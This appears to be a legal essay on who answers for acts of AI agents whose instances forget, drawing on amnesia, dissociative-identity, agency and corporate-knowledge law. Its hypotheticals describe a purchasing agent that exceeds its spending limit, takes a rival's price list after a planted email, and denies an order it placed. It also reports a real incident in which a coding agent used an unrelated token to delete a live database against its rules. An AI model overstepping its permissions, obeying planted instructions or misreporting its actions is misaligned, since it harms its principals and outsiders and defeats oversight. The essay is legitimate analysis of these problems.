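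Kagan's reasoning about the death penalty distinguishes understanding an account of one's past actions from remembering that account later, and the two are easy to confuse in an agent. If the firm shows Thursday's instance the log, the instance can probably explain sensibly what happened to the rival's price list and why the rival is angry, just as the adult can when told about a childhood fight. But unless the firm also gives the agent lasting memory, Friday's instance will know nothing about the price list or Thursday's conversation. The standing agent therefore seems more like the prisoner who can't retain what others tell him than the ordinary amnesiac, whom the state may punish.

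Birch would let Madison escape punishment because he no longer remembers the crime. Neither side of the Court adopted that view, and by the time of the hearing Madison's own lawyers had conceded that forgetting the crime did not by itself rule out punishment.

### Three tests for multiple personalities

An AI agent's instances can look more like several actors than like one defendant with amnesia, because one instance may have done something that the others know nothing about. The nearest human cases involve multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder. A diagnosis requires two or more distinct identities that repeatedly take control of a person's behaviour, along with memory gaps too large to be ordinary forgetting. Some experts doubt that the disorder exists.

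*Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, by Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, compares three tests that American courts have used for defendants with the disorder. In a 1982 Ohio case, Robin Grimsley said that the shock of finding a lump in her breast had brought out another personality, Jennifer, who drank and then drove without Robin's awareness or control. The court held her responsible because only one person had been driving, and whichever personality was in control had been conscious and acting voluntarily.

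In *U.S. v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), the Tenth Circuit looked instead to the *host*, the personality that is usually dominant. Bridget Denny-Shaffer disguised herself as a medical student, took a newborn from a hospital nursery and drove it to another state, where she told a former boyfriend that the child was his. A jury convicted her of kidnapping. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial court had ignored evidence that her host personality neither controlled the abduction nor knew about it. That evidence could support an insanity defence.

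In *State v. Rodrigues* (1984), a court in Hawaii held that judges must examine each personality of a defendant with multiple personalities separately. It did not explain what should happen if some personalities were guilty and others innocent.

Courts have reached different results in other cases too. MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder* lists a 1978 rape case in which the court found the defendant not culpable because he lacked an integrated personality. It also lists a 1980 murder case in which the court held that multiple personalities do not rule out criminal responsibility.

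The legal scholar Elyn Saks defended a position close to the Hawaii test in *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), written with Behnke. She held that a person with the disorder isn't responsible unless every personality either took part in the crime or could have prevented it and didn't. Some personalities have their own memories, character and sense of self, and may count as separate persons. Punishing the body would then mean jailing the innocent along with the guilty, and under the law, it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to jail one innocent person. Saks argued that her conclusion holds even if the personalities are only person-like, or are fragments of one deeply divided person. A crime by a fragment may not represent the whole person, and courts have already excused people for what they did while sleepwalking or under hypnotic suggestion.

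Behnke and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later argued against the claim that the personalities are separate persons. Saks had relied on a list of features that make something a person, such as rationality, language and self-consciousness. They replied that such a list can distinguish persons from plants, but not one person from another. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were both rational and both used language, but they were the same man.

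They proposed that two personalities belong to one person if they share a body and a brain, their chains of memory lead back to the same experiences (such as a childhood before the disorder began), and nobody else has those memories. They denied that memory is *necessary*, since a man with total amnesia still has the same parents, children and social security number. They also thought it didn't matter that Robin couldn't control Jennifer, because nobody can control their past self, and if that were an excuse, "all criminals would go free". They concluded that a court should look at the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, as the Ohio court did.

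### How far instances resemble personalities

The comparison fits the purchasing agent well in some ways. Monday's instance had full control of the agent's account when it took the price list, and Thursday's instance didn't know about the theft and couldn't have stopped it. The tests give very different answers when applied to the theft.

| Test | Whose state of mind counts | Closest match in the purchasing agent | Result for the theft |
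|---|---|---|---|
| Grimsley | The personality in control | Monday's instance | Depends on what that instance knew about its permissions |
| Denny-Shaffer | The host | No clear match | No answer |
| Rodrigues | Each personality | Every instance that counts as part of the agent | Mixed, with no rule for combining the verdicts |
| Saks | Each personality, and all must have acquiesced | The same instances | Not responsible, since later ones could not have prevented it |

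The host test fails for an AI agent because no instance is the usual or dominant one. The standing agent, with its name and account, can't serve as the host either, because it has no awareness apart from its instances. Saks's rule would excuse any agent that ever starts a new session. That seems too lenient, although she designed the rule to protect innocent people in a shared body, not for software.

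The Ohio test works best, mainly because it focuses on Monday's instance. An investigator would check whether that instance's context contained the server's access rules and whether its reasoning mentioned them, and could ignore what Thursday's instance knows. But in Grimsley's case, applying the test also settled whom to punish, because only one woman was on trial. Finding that Monday's instance knew it had no permission doesn't show who should be held responsible now.

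None of the conditions that led Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke to treat personalities as one person clearly holds for instances. Monday's and Thursday's instances may have run on different machines, each with its own copy of the weights. These copies are exactly alike, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke distinguish being exactly alike from being the same thing. If hypnosis gave two men indistinguishable experiences of the same breakfast, there would still be two men. Training is the nearest thing to a shared childhood, but the instances share it with every other copy of the model. A note about an old delivery could link Monday's instance to Thursday's, but anyone can copy a note.

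Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke observe that a court can't jail or hospitalise one personality without the others, so it has to treat them as a unit whatever philosophers decide. The AI case also differs in practice, because the firm can end one session or close the agent's account without affecting anybody else who uses the model. But retraining the model changes every later instance that runs on the new weights, including those at firms that had nothing to do with the theft.

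The philosopher Jennifer Radden's book *Divided Minds and Successive Selves* (1996) asks whether some divided people are better described as a series of selves, one following another. That description fits Monday's and Thursday's instances better than the idea of rival personalities in one head does, at least when a firm runs the instances one at a time. It no longer fits when a firm runs dozens at once, as many do.

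### When the firm is the defendant

The factors from Wilson's case protect an accused person's liberty and right to a fair trial, neither of which the purchasing agent has. If the rival sues over its price list, or a prosecutor brings charges, the defendant will be the firm, which can hire a lawyer and follow the proceedings but may lack information about what happened on Monday. The useful part of Wright's list then helps assess whether the firm can defend itself using the logs.

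Suppose the firm's defence is that Monday's instance fetched the price list because it followed instructions in a planted email. How well the firm can argue this depends on whether it still has the full transcript or only a log of the agent's actions.

| Factor from Wilson | Full transcript kept | Only a log of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the lawyer | Managers can explain the settings, and the lawyer can read what the instance read | Managers can explain the settings |
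| Testifying | Managers can testify about their instructions; a later instance adds little | The same |
| Reconstructing the events | The email is there, and an expert can rerun the session without it | The download is there, but its cause may be lost |
| Help from the other side | Useful as a check on the firm's records | Vital, since the rival's server may hold the only other trace |
| Strength of the case | The court can test the planted-email defence | The taking is easy to prove and the defence is guesswork |
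| Other circumstances | Whether the transcript is genuine | Why the transcript is missing |

The firm has the same amnesiac agent in both columns of this example, and only the records differ. This comparison is close to McGuire's original test, under which Wilson's missing memory mattered only if nothing else could supply what he would have remembered.

Wright's presumption is harder to apply to the firm. Wilson, who didn't choose his amnesia, got the benefit of any substantial doubt about a lost defence. The firm could likewise argue that because the missing transcript might have cleared it, the court should presume that it would have. But if the firm itself switched off the agent's memory and deleted the transcripts, giving it the presumption would reward it for keeping fewer records. A firm whose provider erased the records without warning has a better claim, though it still chose the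 provider and the rival didn't. Which party should keep the records, and what follows if it destroys them, are questions for the rules on liability.

Missing records can also hurt the accuser. Wilson's amnesia could only have weakened his defence, because the prosecution had its witnesses and the wreck. The rival may be able to prove from its server that the firm's agent took the list, but it may need the transcript to prove that a manager asked the agent to take it. If the transcript is gone, nobody at the firm has to feign amnesia, because the manager can truthfully say that the agent has no record of such a request.

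## When does a principal answer for an act its agent has forgotten?

If the supplier sues over the 500 pumps, it probably won't help the firm's managers to say, truthfully, that they never saw the order and that their agent knows nothing about it. Under agency law, the rules on when one party's acts bind another, the outcome depends on what happened up to the moment of the order and on what the managers did once they found out, not on whether Thursday's instance remembers the order.

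### How an agent's act binds its principal

The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). In a Restatement, judges, lawyers and academics summarize judge-made law. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute.

An agent has *actual authority* if, "at the time of taking action", it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. This authority covers acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The instruction "Spend at most €20,000" is clear, but an unclear one is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it in context, under the test reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*.

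*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. A firm that gives somebody a buyer's job title, email account and signature usually can't hold outsiders to a spending limit it never told them about.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

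Employers are also liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

| Route | What the outsider must show | The time that matters |
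|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believed the principal wanted the act | When the agent acted |
| Apparent authority | The outsider reasonably believed in the agent's authority because of the principal's conduct | When the outsider dealt with the agent |
| Ratification | The principal approved the act, knowing the facts | When the principal approved |
| Employer liability | An employee committed a tort within the scope of employment | When the employee acted |

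An agent's memory can matter if it fails before the act. Suppose an automatic summary removed the €20,000 limit from Monday's context and left only "restock the pumps". The instance might then have reasonably believed that the firm wanted the larger order, and a court might find actual authority. The firm would object that a human buyer who forgot a spending limit would not be acting reasonably. But unlike a human buyer's employer, the firm chose the software that lost the limit.

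Ratification depends on what the principal's own people know, so a false denial from the agent can delay it. Suppose the agent tells the warehouse staff that there was no order. When the pumps arrive on Friday, the staff assume they belong to an older contract and install 40 of them. The firm has not ratified the €60,000 order, because nobody there knows about it. If the managers then read the invoice and the log and keep using the pumps, the firm has probably ratified it.

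Ending a session doesn't undo the agent's earlier acts. An agent loses its actual authority when it ceases to exist, but what it has already done still stands. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, because it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Suppose the firm tells the agent on Tuesday to stop buying, and Wednesday's instance, which never received the message, places another order. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent has notice of something its current instance never saw, but the supplier can ignore that dispute if nobody told it about the withdrawal.

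### A token in the wrong file

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, just over a day later, before anyone had recovered the data.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when a credential failed to match. It searched for another and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the best backup Crane could then find was three months old.

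The agent almost certainly had no actual authority to wipe the storage volume. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent's rules also forbade destructive or irreversible git commands (git is a tool that tracks changes to code) unless the user requested them. That rule doesn't literally cover databases, but a reasonable person in the agent's position would be unlikely to conclude that wiping a storage volume was fine. Finding the token in a file also didn't give the agent permission to use it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

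It is less clear whether the agent had apparent authority. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab stresses that the request was authenticated and that the system treated it like any other. Railway could argue that PocketOS had created the token and that a request bearing it appeared to come from PocketOS.

PocketOS could reply that an outsider's belief must come from the principal's conduct, and that creating a token for domain work signals authority over domains. The token's power to delete volumes came from Railway's design. Crane says Railway gave no warning of that power. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. A court could reasonably decide either way.

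PocketOS clearly did not ratify the deletion, since Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway later recovered all the data and now delays deletions made through that route by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

The agent could still describe what it had done, and it wrote Crane a confession. These arguments would have been the same if its session had ended before it confessed and a new instance had denied everything, because they depend on the token, the instructions and Railway's design.

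### Agent or tool?

The analysis so far has treated AI agents like human ones, but the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. Its official commentary classes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. A legal agent must also be loyal to its principal and stay within its authority, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to have such duties.

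An agent that chooses a supplier, compares offers and settles a price is doing a human buyer's job, and the rules on authority were written for disputes about that job. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, rejects the argument that AI systems can't be legally responsible because they are not "real" agents with consciousness or free will. Law is a social construct, so legislators can attach responsibility to whatever entities they choose. This need not let people avoid responsibility, because the law could hold both them and the software responsible.

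Waltermann also describes a gap that the tool view can leave in German contract law. A software agent can't be liable for breaking a contract because it lacks the legal capacity to act. If the agent's operator shows that the operator itself violated no contractual obligation, the other party bears the loss.

American officials seem to prefer the tool view. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, promised in September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". The promise has no legal force.

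### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Legislators have mostly made it unnecessary to settle that dispute for contracts. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the American model statute whose attribution rule applies to the signature on the pump order, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions. The drafters' comment treats these programs as tools, despite their name. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

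The UN's commission on trade law went further with its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to carry it out. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

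Under these rules, the pump order can be valid even though no human at the firm knew about it on Monday. If nobody had to know about it then, the agent's having forgotten it by Thursday can hardly matter.

When an automated contract goes wrong, a court may need to know what somebody was thinking. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and most of the offers to trade ether for bitcoin disappeared. Quoine's software then made some other customers buy ether at the best price left, about 10 bitcoin each, which B2C2's program had offered as a fallback. That was roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

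Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Since programs had made the trades, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time of writing it until the trades. The programmer had set the fallback price in case market data failed, without expecting to profit from anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and considered the error obvious.

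The majority reasoned about deterministic programs, which always respond in the same way to the same input. A programmer has in effect chosen those responses in advance, so it makes sense to ask what the programmer was thinking. But nobody chose in advance that a language model would order 500 pumps. Mance's approach looks more workable for an AI agent because a court can apply it without finding a human mind behind each decision. Under either approach, what anyone forgot after the trade is irrelevant.

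In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it said that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so the tribunal did not have to rely on the chatbot's memory.

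### Liability for a tort the agent may be unable to commit

The price list is a harder case than the pumps because the rival never dealt with the firm and has no contract to enforce. If a human buyer had taken the list to help the firm negotiate, the rival could probably rely on employer liability, because the buyer would have been serving the firm's purposes. The firm would then have to pay however carefully it had supervised its staff.

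But this rule makes an employer answer for an *employee's* tort, and an AI agent may be unable to commit one. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an act is a tort only if it breaches a legal duty, and that the law currently imposes duties on persons, which AI agents are not. If Monday's instance had no duty to stay out of the rival's server, it committed no tort for which the firm could answer.

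*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, a 2024 essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, addresses a similar problem. Ayres and Balkin assume that AI systems have no intentions and hold the people who design, deploy and use them responsible. They conclude that courts should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of what it does. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care a principal owes to others. The rival could then compare the conduct of Monday's instance with what the law requires of a human buyer, and would not have to prove that the instance meant to steal anything.

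O'Keefe prefers to give AI agents actual legal duties, without giving them rights or making them persons. Employer liability could then work as it does for human staff, because the agent would have a duty to breach. Under the alternative, which O'Keefe calls the "Fictive Approach", a court would ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This works less well as agents become less like people. Agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memory, and a judge would struggle to say whether a human who did those things had acted reasonably. O'Keefe adds that courts may need new rules on when several instances of a model count as one actor, which the Fictive Approach would not supply.

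Ayres and Balkin's approach seems to be enough for the price list, because people also copy files from servers without permission and courts know how to judge it. O'Keefe's argument is stronger for wrongs with no human counterpart, such as an agent deleting its own notes during a dispute.

The rival could also avoid the problem by suing the firm for its own carelessness, as Moffatt in effect did with Air Canada. The firm gave an agent access to the internet and perhaps failed to restrict which servers it could reach. This claim is weaker than one based on employer liability, because it would fail if the firm had taken every sensible precaution. The rival might also sue the developer for a defective product, under separate rules.

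California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, observes that the statute doesn't settle who is liable when one company's agent hands work to another company's agent, which calls on a third. No person chose that combination, and the first company may not know which agents took part. Under the Restatement, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. A firm could apply the same principle by stating in its AI agent's permissions whether the agent may delegate.

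### What the firm knows after its agent forgets

Forgetting matters more to legal rules that depend on what a party knew than to the rules on authority. Suppose an instance of the purchasing agent read in March that the manufacturer had recalled this model of pump because of a faulty seal, but saved no note. Monday's instance then ordered 500 of the pumps, and in May the firm sold 100 to a customer with an assurance that it knew of no defects. If the law treats the firm as still knowing about the recall, the assurance may be fraud. The firm would also find it harder to complain to its own supplier about a defect it knew of when it ordered.

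A principal can't normally avoid responsibility by showing that its agent never passed the information on. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott 2003) discusses the rule that became section 5.03 of the Restatement, whose drafting DeMott led. Courts *impute* to a principal the facts that its agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. Without this rule, a principal could hint to its agents that it would rather not hear bad news, and an outsider could rarely prove it. If the purchasing agent counts as a legal agent, or courts treat it as one for this purpose, the law would treat the firm as having known about the recall in March.

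It is less clear whether the firm still knows on Monday. In DeMott's view, a principal is not deemed to know a fact that its agent has forgotten by the time the agent acts for it. This may not help the firm, because the cases DeMott cites are mostly about agents who learned the fact before they began working for that principal. In an 1889 New York case, a lawyer who handled an enormous number of mortgages had dealt with one for an earlier client, then acted for the University of Rochester over the same property. The court would treat the university as knowing about the earlier mortgage only on clear proof that the lawyer had it in mind while acting for the university.

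DeMott explains that agents have no duty to future clients to remember what they know. The purchasing agent was already working for the firm in March, so that excuse does not apply.

Judges have been most willing to excuse forgetting where a rule protects anyone who acts honestly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. White-Phillips Co* (1935), a dealer bought eight stolen $1,000 bonds about three weeks after the theft. The justices assumed that a printed notice describing the bonds had reached the dealer's offices before the purchase and that the staff had forgotten it. Under Illinois law, a buyer lost this protection only through actual knowledge of the problem or bad faith, so the dealer won. The justices wanted bonds to circulate freely, which they couldn't do if old notices bound dealers for ever. But under the rule they adopted, a buyer may not deliberately ignore a notice, use tricks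 to avoid learning its contents, or "purposely forget it".

Forgetting has helped people much less when they already owed a duty. In *AON Pension Trustees Ltd v MCP Pension Trustees Ltd* (2010), the English Court of Appeal dealt with trustees who wound up a pension scheme and forgot 32 members who had joined from another one. The scheme seemed to have £2.67 million left over, and the trustees spent it on bonuses for the members they remembered. A statute protected trustees from claims they had no "notice" of when they paid out. Lord Justice Elias held that it was "quite impossible to say that notice lapses with memory".

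An earlier English judge, Sir Robert Megarry, said that people should not count as knowing what they have genuinely forgotten. Elias replied that Megarry had been deciding whether to impose a trustee's duties on someone. The pension trustees already had those duties, and were trying to escape them on the ground that they had forgotten whom they owed.

Judges have also worried about false claims of forgetting. In the New York Court of Appeals' *First National Bank v. Fazzari* (1961), a man had tricked Mike Fazzari, who apparently couldn't read English, into signing a note for $400. Fazzari warned a bank's cashier, who told him "not to worry". About three months later the same cashier, having forgotten the warning, accepted the note and paid out on it. The judges did not let the bank rely on the cashier's forgetting, mainly because of the assurance to Fazzari. They added that a lapse of memory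 is "too easily pleaded" and too difficult to disprove.

Monday's context would show that the forgetting was real, but the firm's settings and logs would also show that the firm could have kept the information and didn't. DeMott thinks courts should presume that an agent still has recently acquired information in mind, because it can be attractive to forget "bad facts". That reasoning is stronger for a firm that can arrange the forgetting in advance. If the firm had turned off memory to keep its buyers ignorant of recalls, it would have forgotten the recalls on purpose, and even the lenient rule for bond dealers would not protect it.

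Most firms will have left the settings alone without thinking about recalls at all. The answer then depends on how the news arrived:

- If the manufacturer sent a formal recall notice to the purchasing address, the firm should still have notice of it on Monday. A notification takes effect when it reaches an agent with authority to receive it, even if the agent never passes it on, and on Elias's reasoning it does not lapse.
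- If the instance merely came across the recall in a news article, the firm has a better case. It could fairly say in May that its assurance was mistaken, not dishonest. It may still be liable for carelessness.
- If a manager knew about the recall and left an uninformed instance to give the assurance, the instance's ignorance is no defence. DeMott compares an agent in this position to a printed catalogue that the principal knows is wrong.

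German courts have an approach that may suit AI agents better than asking what an instance has in mind. According to Schellenberg's *Wissenszurechnung im Konzern*, the Federal Court of Justice took up a theory in 1990 and 1996 based on a firm's duty to organise its knowledge. Under such a duty, a firm counts as knowing what it should have filed and looked up. A purchasing department should keep recall notices, so the firm would count as knowing about this one whatever happened to the March session. Whether courts should also combine facts that different employees hold separately is a further question about companies.

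### Does the firm owe €60,000?

If the €20,000 limit was in Monday's context, the instance had no actual authority to place the order, and the supplier has to rely on the authority the agent appeared to have. The firm had set up a purchasing agent, given it a certificate in the firm's name and connected it to the ordering system. None of this revealed a limit. If the firm had paid for the agent's earlier orders without complaint, the supplier's belief in its authority would be even more reasonable.

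The tool view gives almost the same result. It treats the order as the firm's own act and the breach of the limit as a mistake inside the firm. Such a mistake would normally excuse the firm only if the supplier knew or should have known about it. On either view, the outcome depends on whether the supplier could reasonably take the order at face value on Monday. On the facts given, it could, so the firm must honour a contract for €60,000.

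Some added facts would change this. The supplier's belief would not have been reasonable if a signed statement of the agent's limits had come with the order. The belief would also be harder to defend if the firm had never before spent more than €4,000 with the supplier, since an order 15 times larger should be checked by phone. If the supplier had planted the hidden instruction to buy 500 pumps, it could not honestly believe that the firm wanted them. And if the supplier used an AI sales agent that wrote "this is probably a typing error" in its reasoning before it accepted the order, that line would be strong evidence against the supplier, even if the sales agent had forgotten it by Thursday.

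If the firm refuses delivery, it may owe less than the full price. A supplier in the United States that can sell the pumps elsewhere normally recovers only its losses. If the supplier resold them at €100 each instead of €120, the firm would owe €10,000 plus the supplier's extra costs.

Thursday's false denial does not cancel Monday's contract. It could make the firm's position worse, because the supplier might treat it as a refusal to perform and claim for breach immediately. American sales law generally lets a party withdraw such a refusal until the other side has acted on it, so the firm should check its log and correct the statement quickly.

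An employer can in principle recover its loss from a human buyer who ignored a spending limit, because agents owe their principals a duty to stay within their authority. An AI purchasing agent has no money and probably no such duty, so the firm bears the loss unless its contract with the developer or the software vendor lets it pass on some of the cost.

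## How does a company stay responsible when its people and records change?

Suppose the supplier of the pumps has still not been paid three years later. By then the purchasing firm's head of purchasing has retired, the employee who set up the agent works elsewhere, and nobody at the firm remembers the order any more than the agent does. The firm still owes the debt, because the law treats it as the same party no matter how many of its people change.

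In the United States, Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the other side in a civil case make a company choose a witness to testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization". The witness need not have been involved at the time, but the company has to prepare them, for example by having them read old files. They may start out knowing as little about Monday as Thursday's instance did, but they have to look things up before testifying, which Thursday's instance didn't do before answering the supplier.

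A company can act only through others, so courts need rules about whose acts and thoughts count as its own. They also need rules for what happens when it merges, sells a division or changes its name.

### Whose acts count as the company's

American federal law treats the acts of almost any employee as the company's own. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction because its staff had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Courts now hold a company liable for an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant to benefit the company (Diamantis 2019, *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*). The employee's rank doesn't matter, and the company stays liable after the employee leaves, as Diamantis points out in *Successor Identity*.

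English law was much narrower for crimes that require a guilty mind. From 1971, according to Morrison Foerster's *Q&A* on recent reforms, prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have caught the mistake. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and another person was at fault. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds counted as another person.

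This made large companies hard to convict, because so many people are involved in their important decisions. Fieldfisher's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* explains that in a case against Barclays over money it raised in 2008, the court wanted proof that the senior people involved had "complete discretion" or "entire autonomy" over the deal.

The Privy Council in London took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used money under Meridian's control to buy a large stake in a listed company without telling the board. A statute required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they had it. Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge the legislators meant to count under this statute, and decided it was that of the people who made the purchase. Otherwise, a company could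 avoid disclosure by having its board pay as little attention as possible. By the same reasoning, if a firm had a duty to disclose what it bought and turned off its agent's memory, a court that counted only what the agent still remembered would defeat the duty's purpose.

Parliament has since extended companies' criminal liability to the acts of less senior people. In *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, Horder (2025) describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to these judge-made rules. Under section 196, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes, including fraud, if a *senior manager* committed them within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

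Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that test and extended it to every offence from 29 June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a company can't use good compliance procedures as a defence and can be liable even when it is the victim of its manager's crime. According to a commentary on Mondaq, prosecutors don't have to show that the company knew about the act, and can still use the directing-mind test instead.

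A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities (quoted in Gateley's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*). Job titles don't matter, but the definition covers only individuals, so an AI agent can't be a senior manager, however large its budget. The table shows how each rule would apply to the rival's price list, assuming that taking it was a crime.

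| Rule | Whose crime becomes the firm's | A junior buyer took the list | The AI agent took it with no human involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Any employee's, if within the job and for the firm's benefit | Firm liable | Doubtful, since the agent is not an employee |
| Directing mind | That of the people at the very top | Firm not liable | Firm not liable |
| Meridian | Depends on the purpose of the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
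| Section 250 | A senior manager's | Firm not liable | Firm not liable |

A British firm that puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing may therefore be harder to convict than one that puts a senior manager in charge. But if the head of purchasing told the agent to take the list, that manager may have committed an offence, and section 250 could then make the firm guilty too. The firm would remain guilty after the manager left, although prosecutors would struggle to prove the instruction if nobody had kept the transcript.

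### Adding up what different people know

Sometimes no single person in a large company knows enough to be guilty. Federal law requires American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Bank of New England did not report 31 such transactions, in which a customer withdrew the cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved a jury instruction to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The court reasoned that companies divide duties and information into small pieces, and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance as a result. It upheld the bank's conviction even though, as Diamantis notes,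 all the employees involved had earlier been acquitted.

The offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully. The judges thought the jury could infer this from an employee's wilful failure to report or from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, and they did not establish it by adding up employees' knowledge. The case is therefore weaker support for adding up mental states than it first seems.

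The D.C. Circuit rejected a broader use of the idea in 2010, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* The government accused a contractor of knowingly making false claims for payment while it had conflicts of interest. The trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew, even if none of them knew that the company was claiming money it wasn't entitled to. The appeals court thought this could make a company liable for knowing something that nobody in it knew, and set the verdict aside.

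The purchasing agent could repeat the bank's pattern fairly closely. Suppose the firm limits spending to €20,000 a day and gives the same instruction to three instances running at once, and each orders €15,000 of pumps. Each instance's context contains the limit and its own order, but none contains the €45,000 total. Courts often treat a firm as knowing what a single agent knows, but here they would have to combine three contexts to conclude that the firm knew it had overspent.

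The case for combining what the three instances knew is stronger than it was for the bank's employees. The firm chose to split the work between them, and its software could have added up the orders in a fraction of a second. If courts never combined such knowledge, a firm could also divide a job so finely that no instance learned enough to recognise a crime. One instance might read the access rules for the rival's server, another download the price list without seeing those rules, and a third negotiate with the prices without knowing where they came from.

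But a firm with thousands of instances would soon "know" a great deal that nobody had worked out. Suppose one instance reads that a certain plastic cracks below –10°C. Another sees in a parts list that the firm's pumps contain this plastic, and a third learns that a customer wants to install them in a cold store. Together these facts imply that the pumps will fail. It would be harsh to say that the firm knew this and lied when it told the customer that the pumps were suitable.

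A reasonable compromise would be to combine only the facts that a competent firm would have brought together in its ordinary records. German courts already apply a similar test when they ask what a firm should have filed and looked up. A purchasing department should total its daily orders, so the firm would count as knowing about the €45,000. Few firms would connect a news article with a parts list, so the firm wouldn't count as knowing about the plastic unless it had a specific duty to test the pumps. Courts should be more careful about combining intentions. If none of the three instances meant to steal anything, their intentions don't combine into an intent to steal, although a manager who divided the task to keep them ignorant may well be guilty of theft.

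This approach also gives no reason to combine the knowledge of every instance of the model. Instances at other firms have the same weights, but the purchasing firm can't see what they have read.

### Mergers, sales and new names

In the United States, Diamantis writes, a company's criminal liability survives even changes much larger than staff turnover. Courts once compared the dissolution of a company to a person's death and held that it ended any prosecution, but statutes have mostly reversed this. When companies merge, the surviving company takes on the debts and liabilities of the others. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that a bank could not escape punishment by merging with another and taking on its identity.

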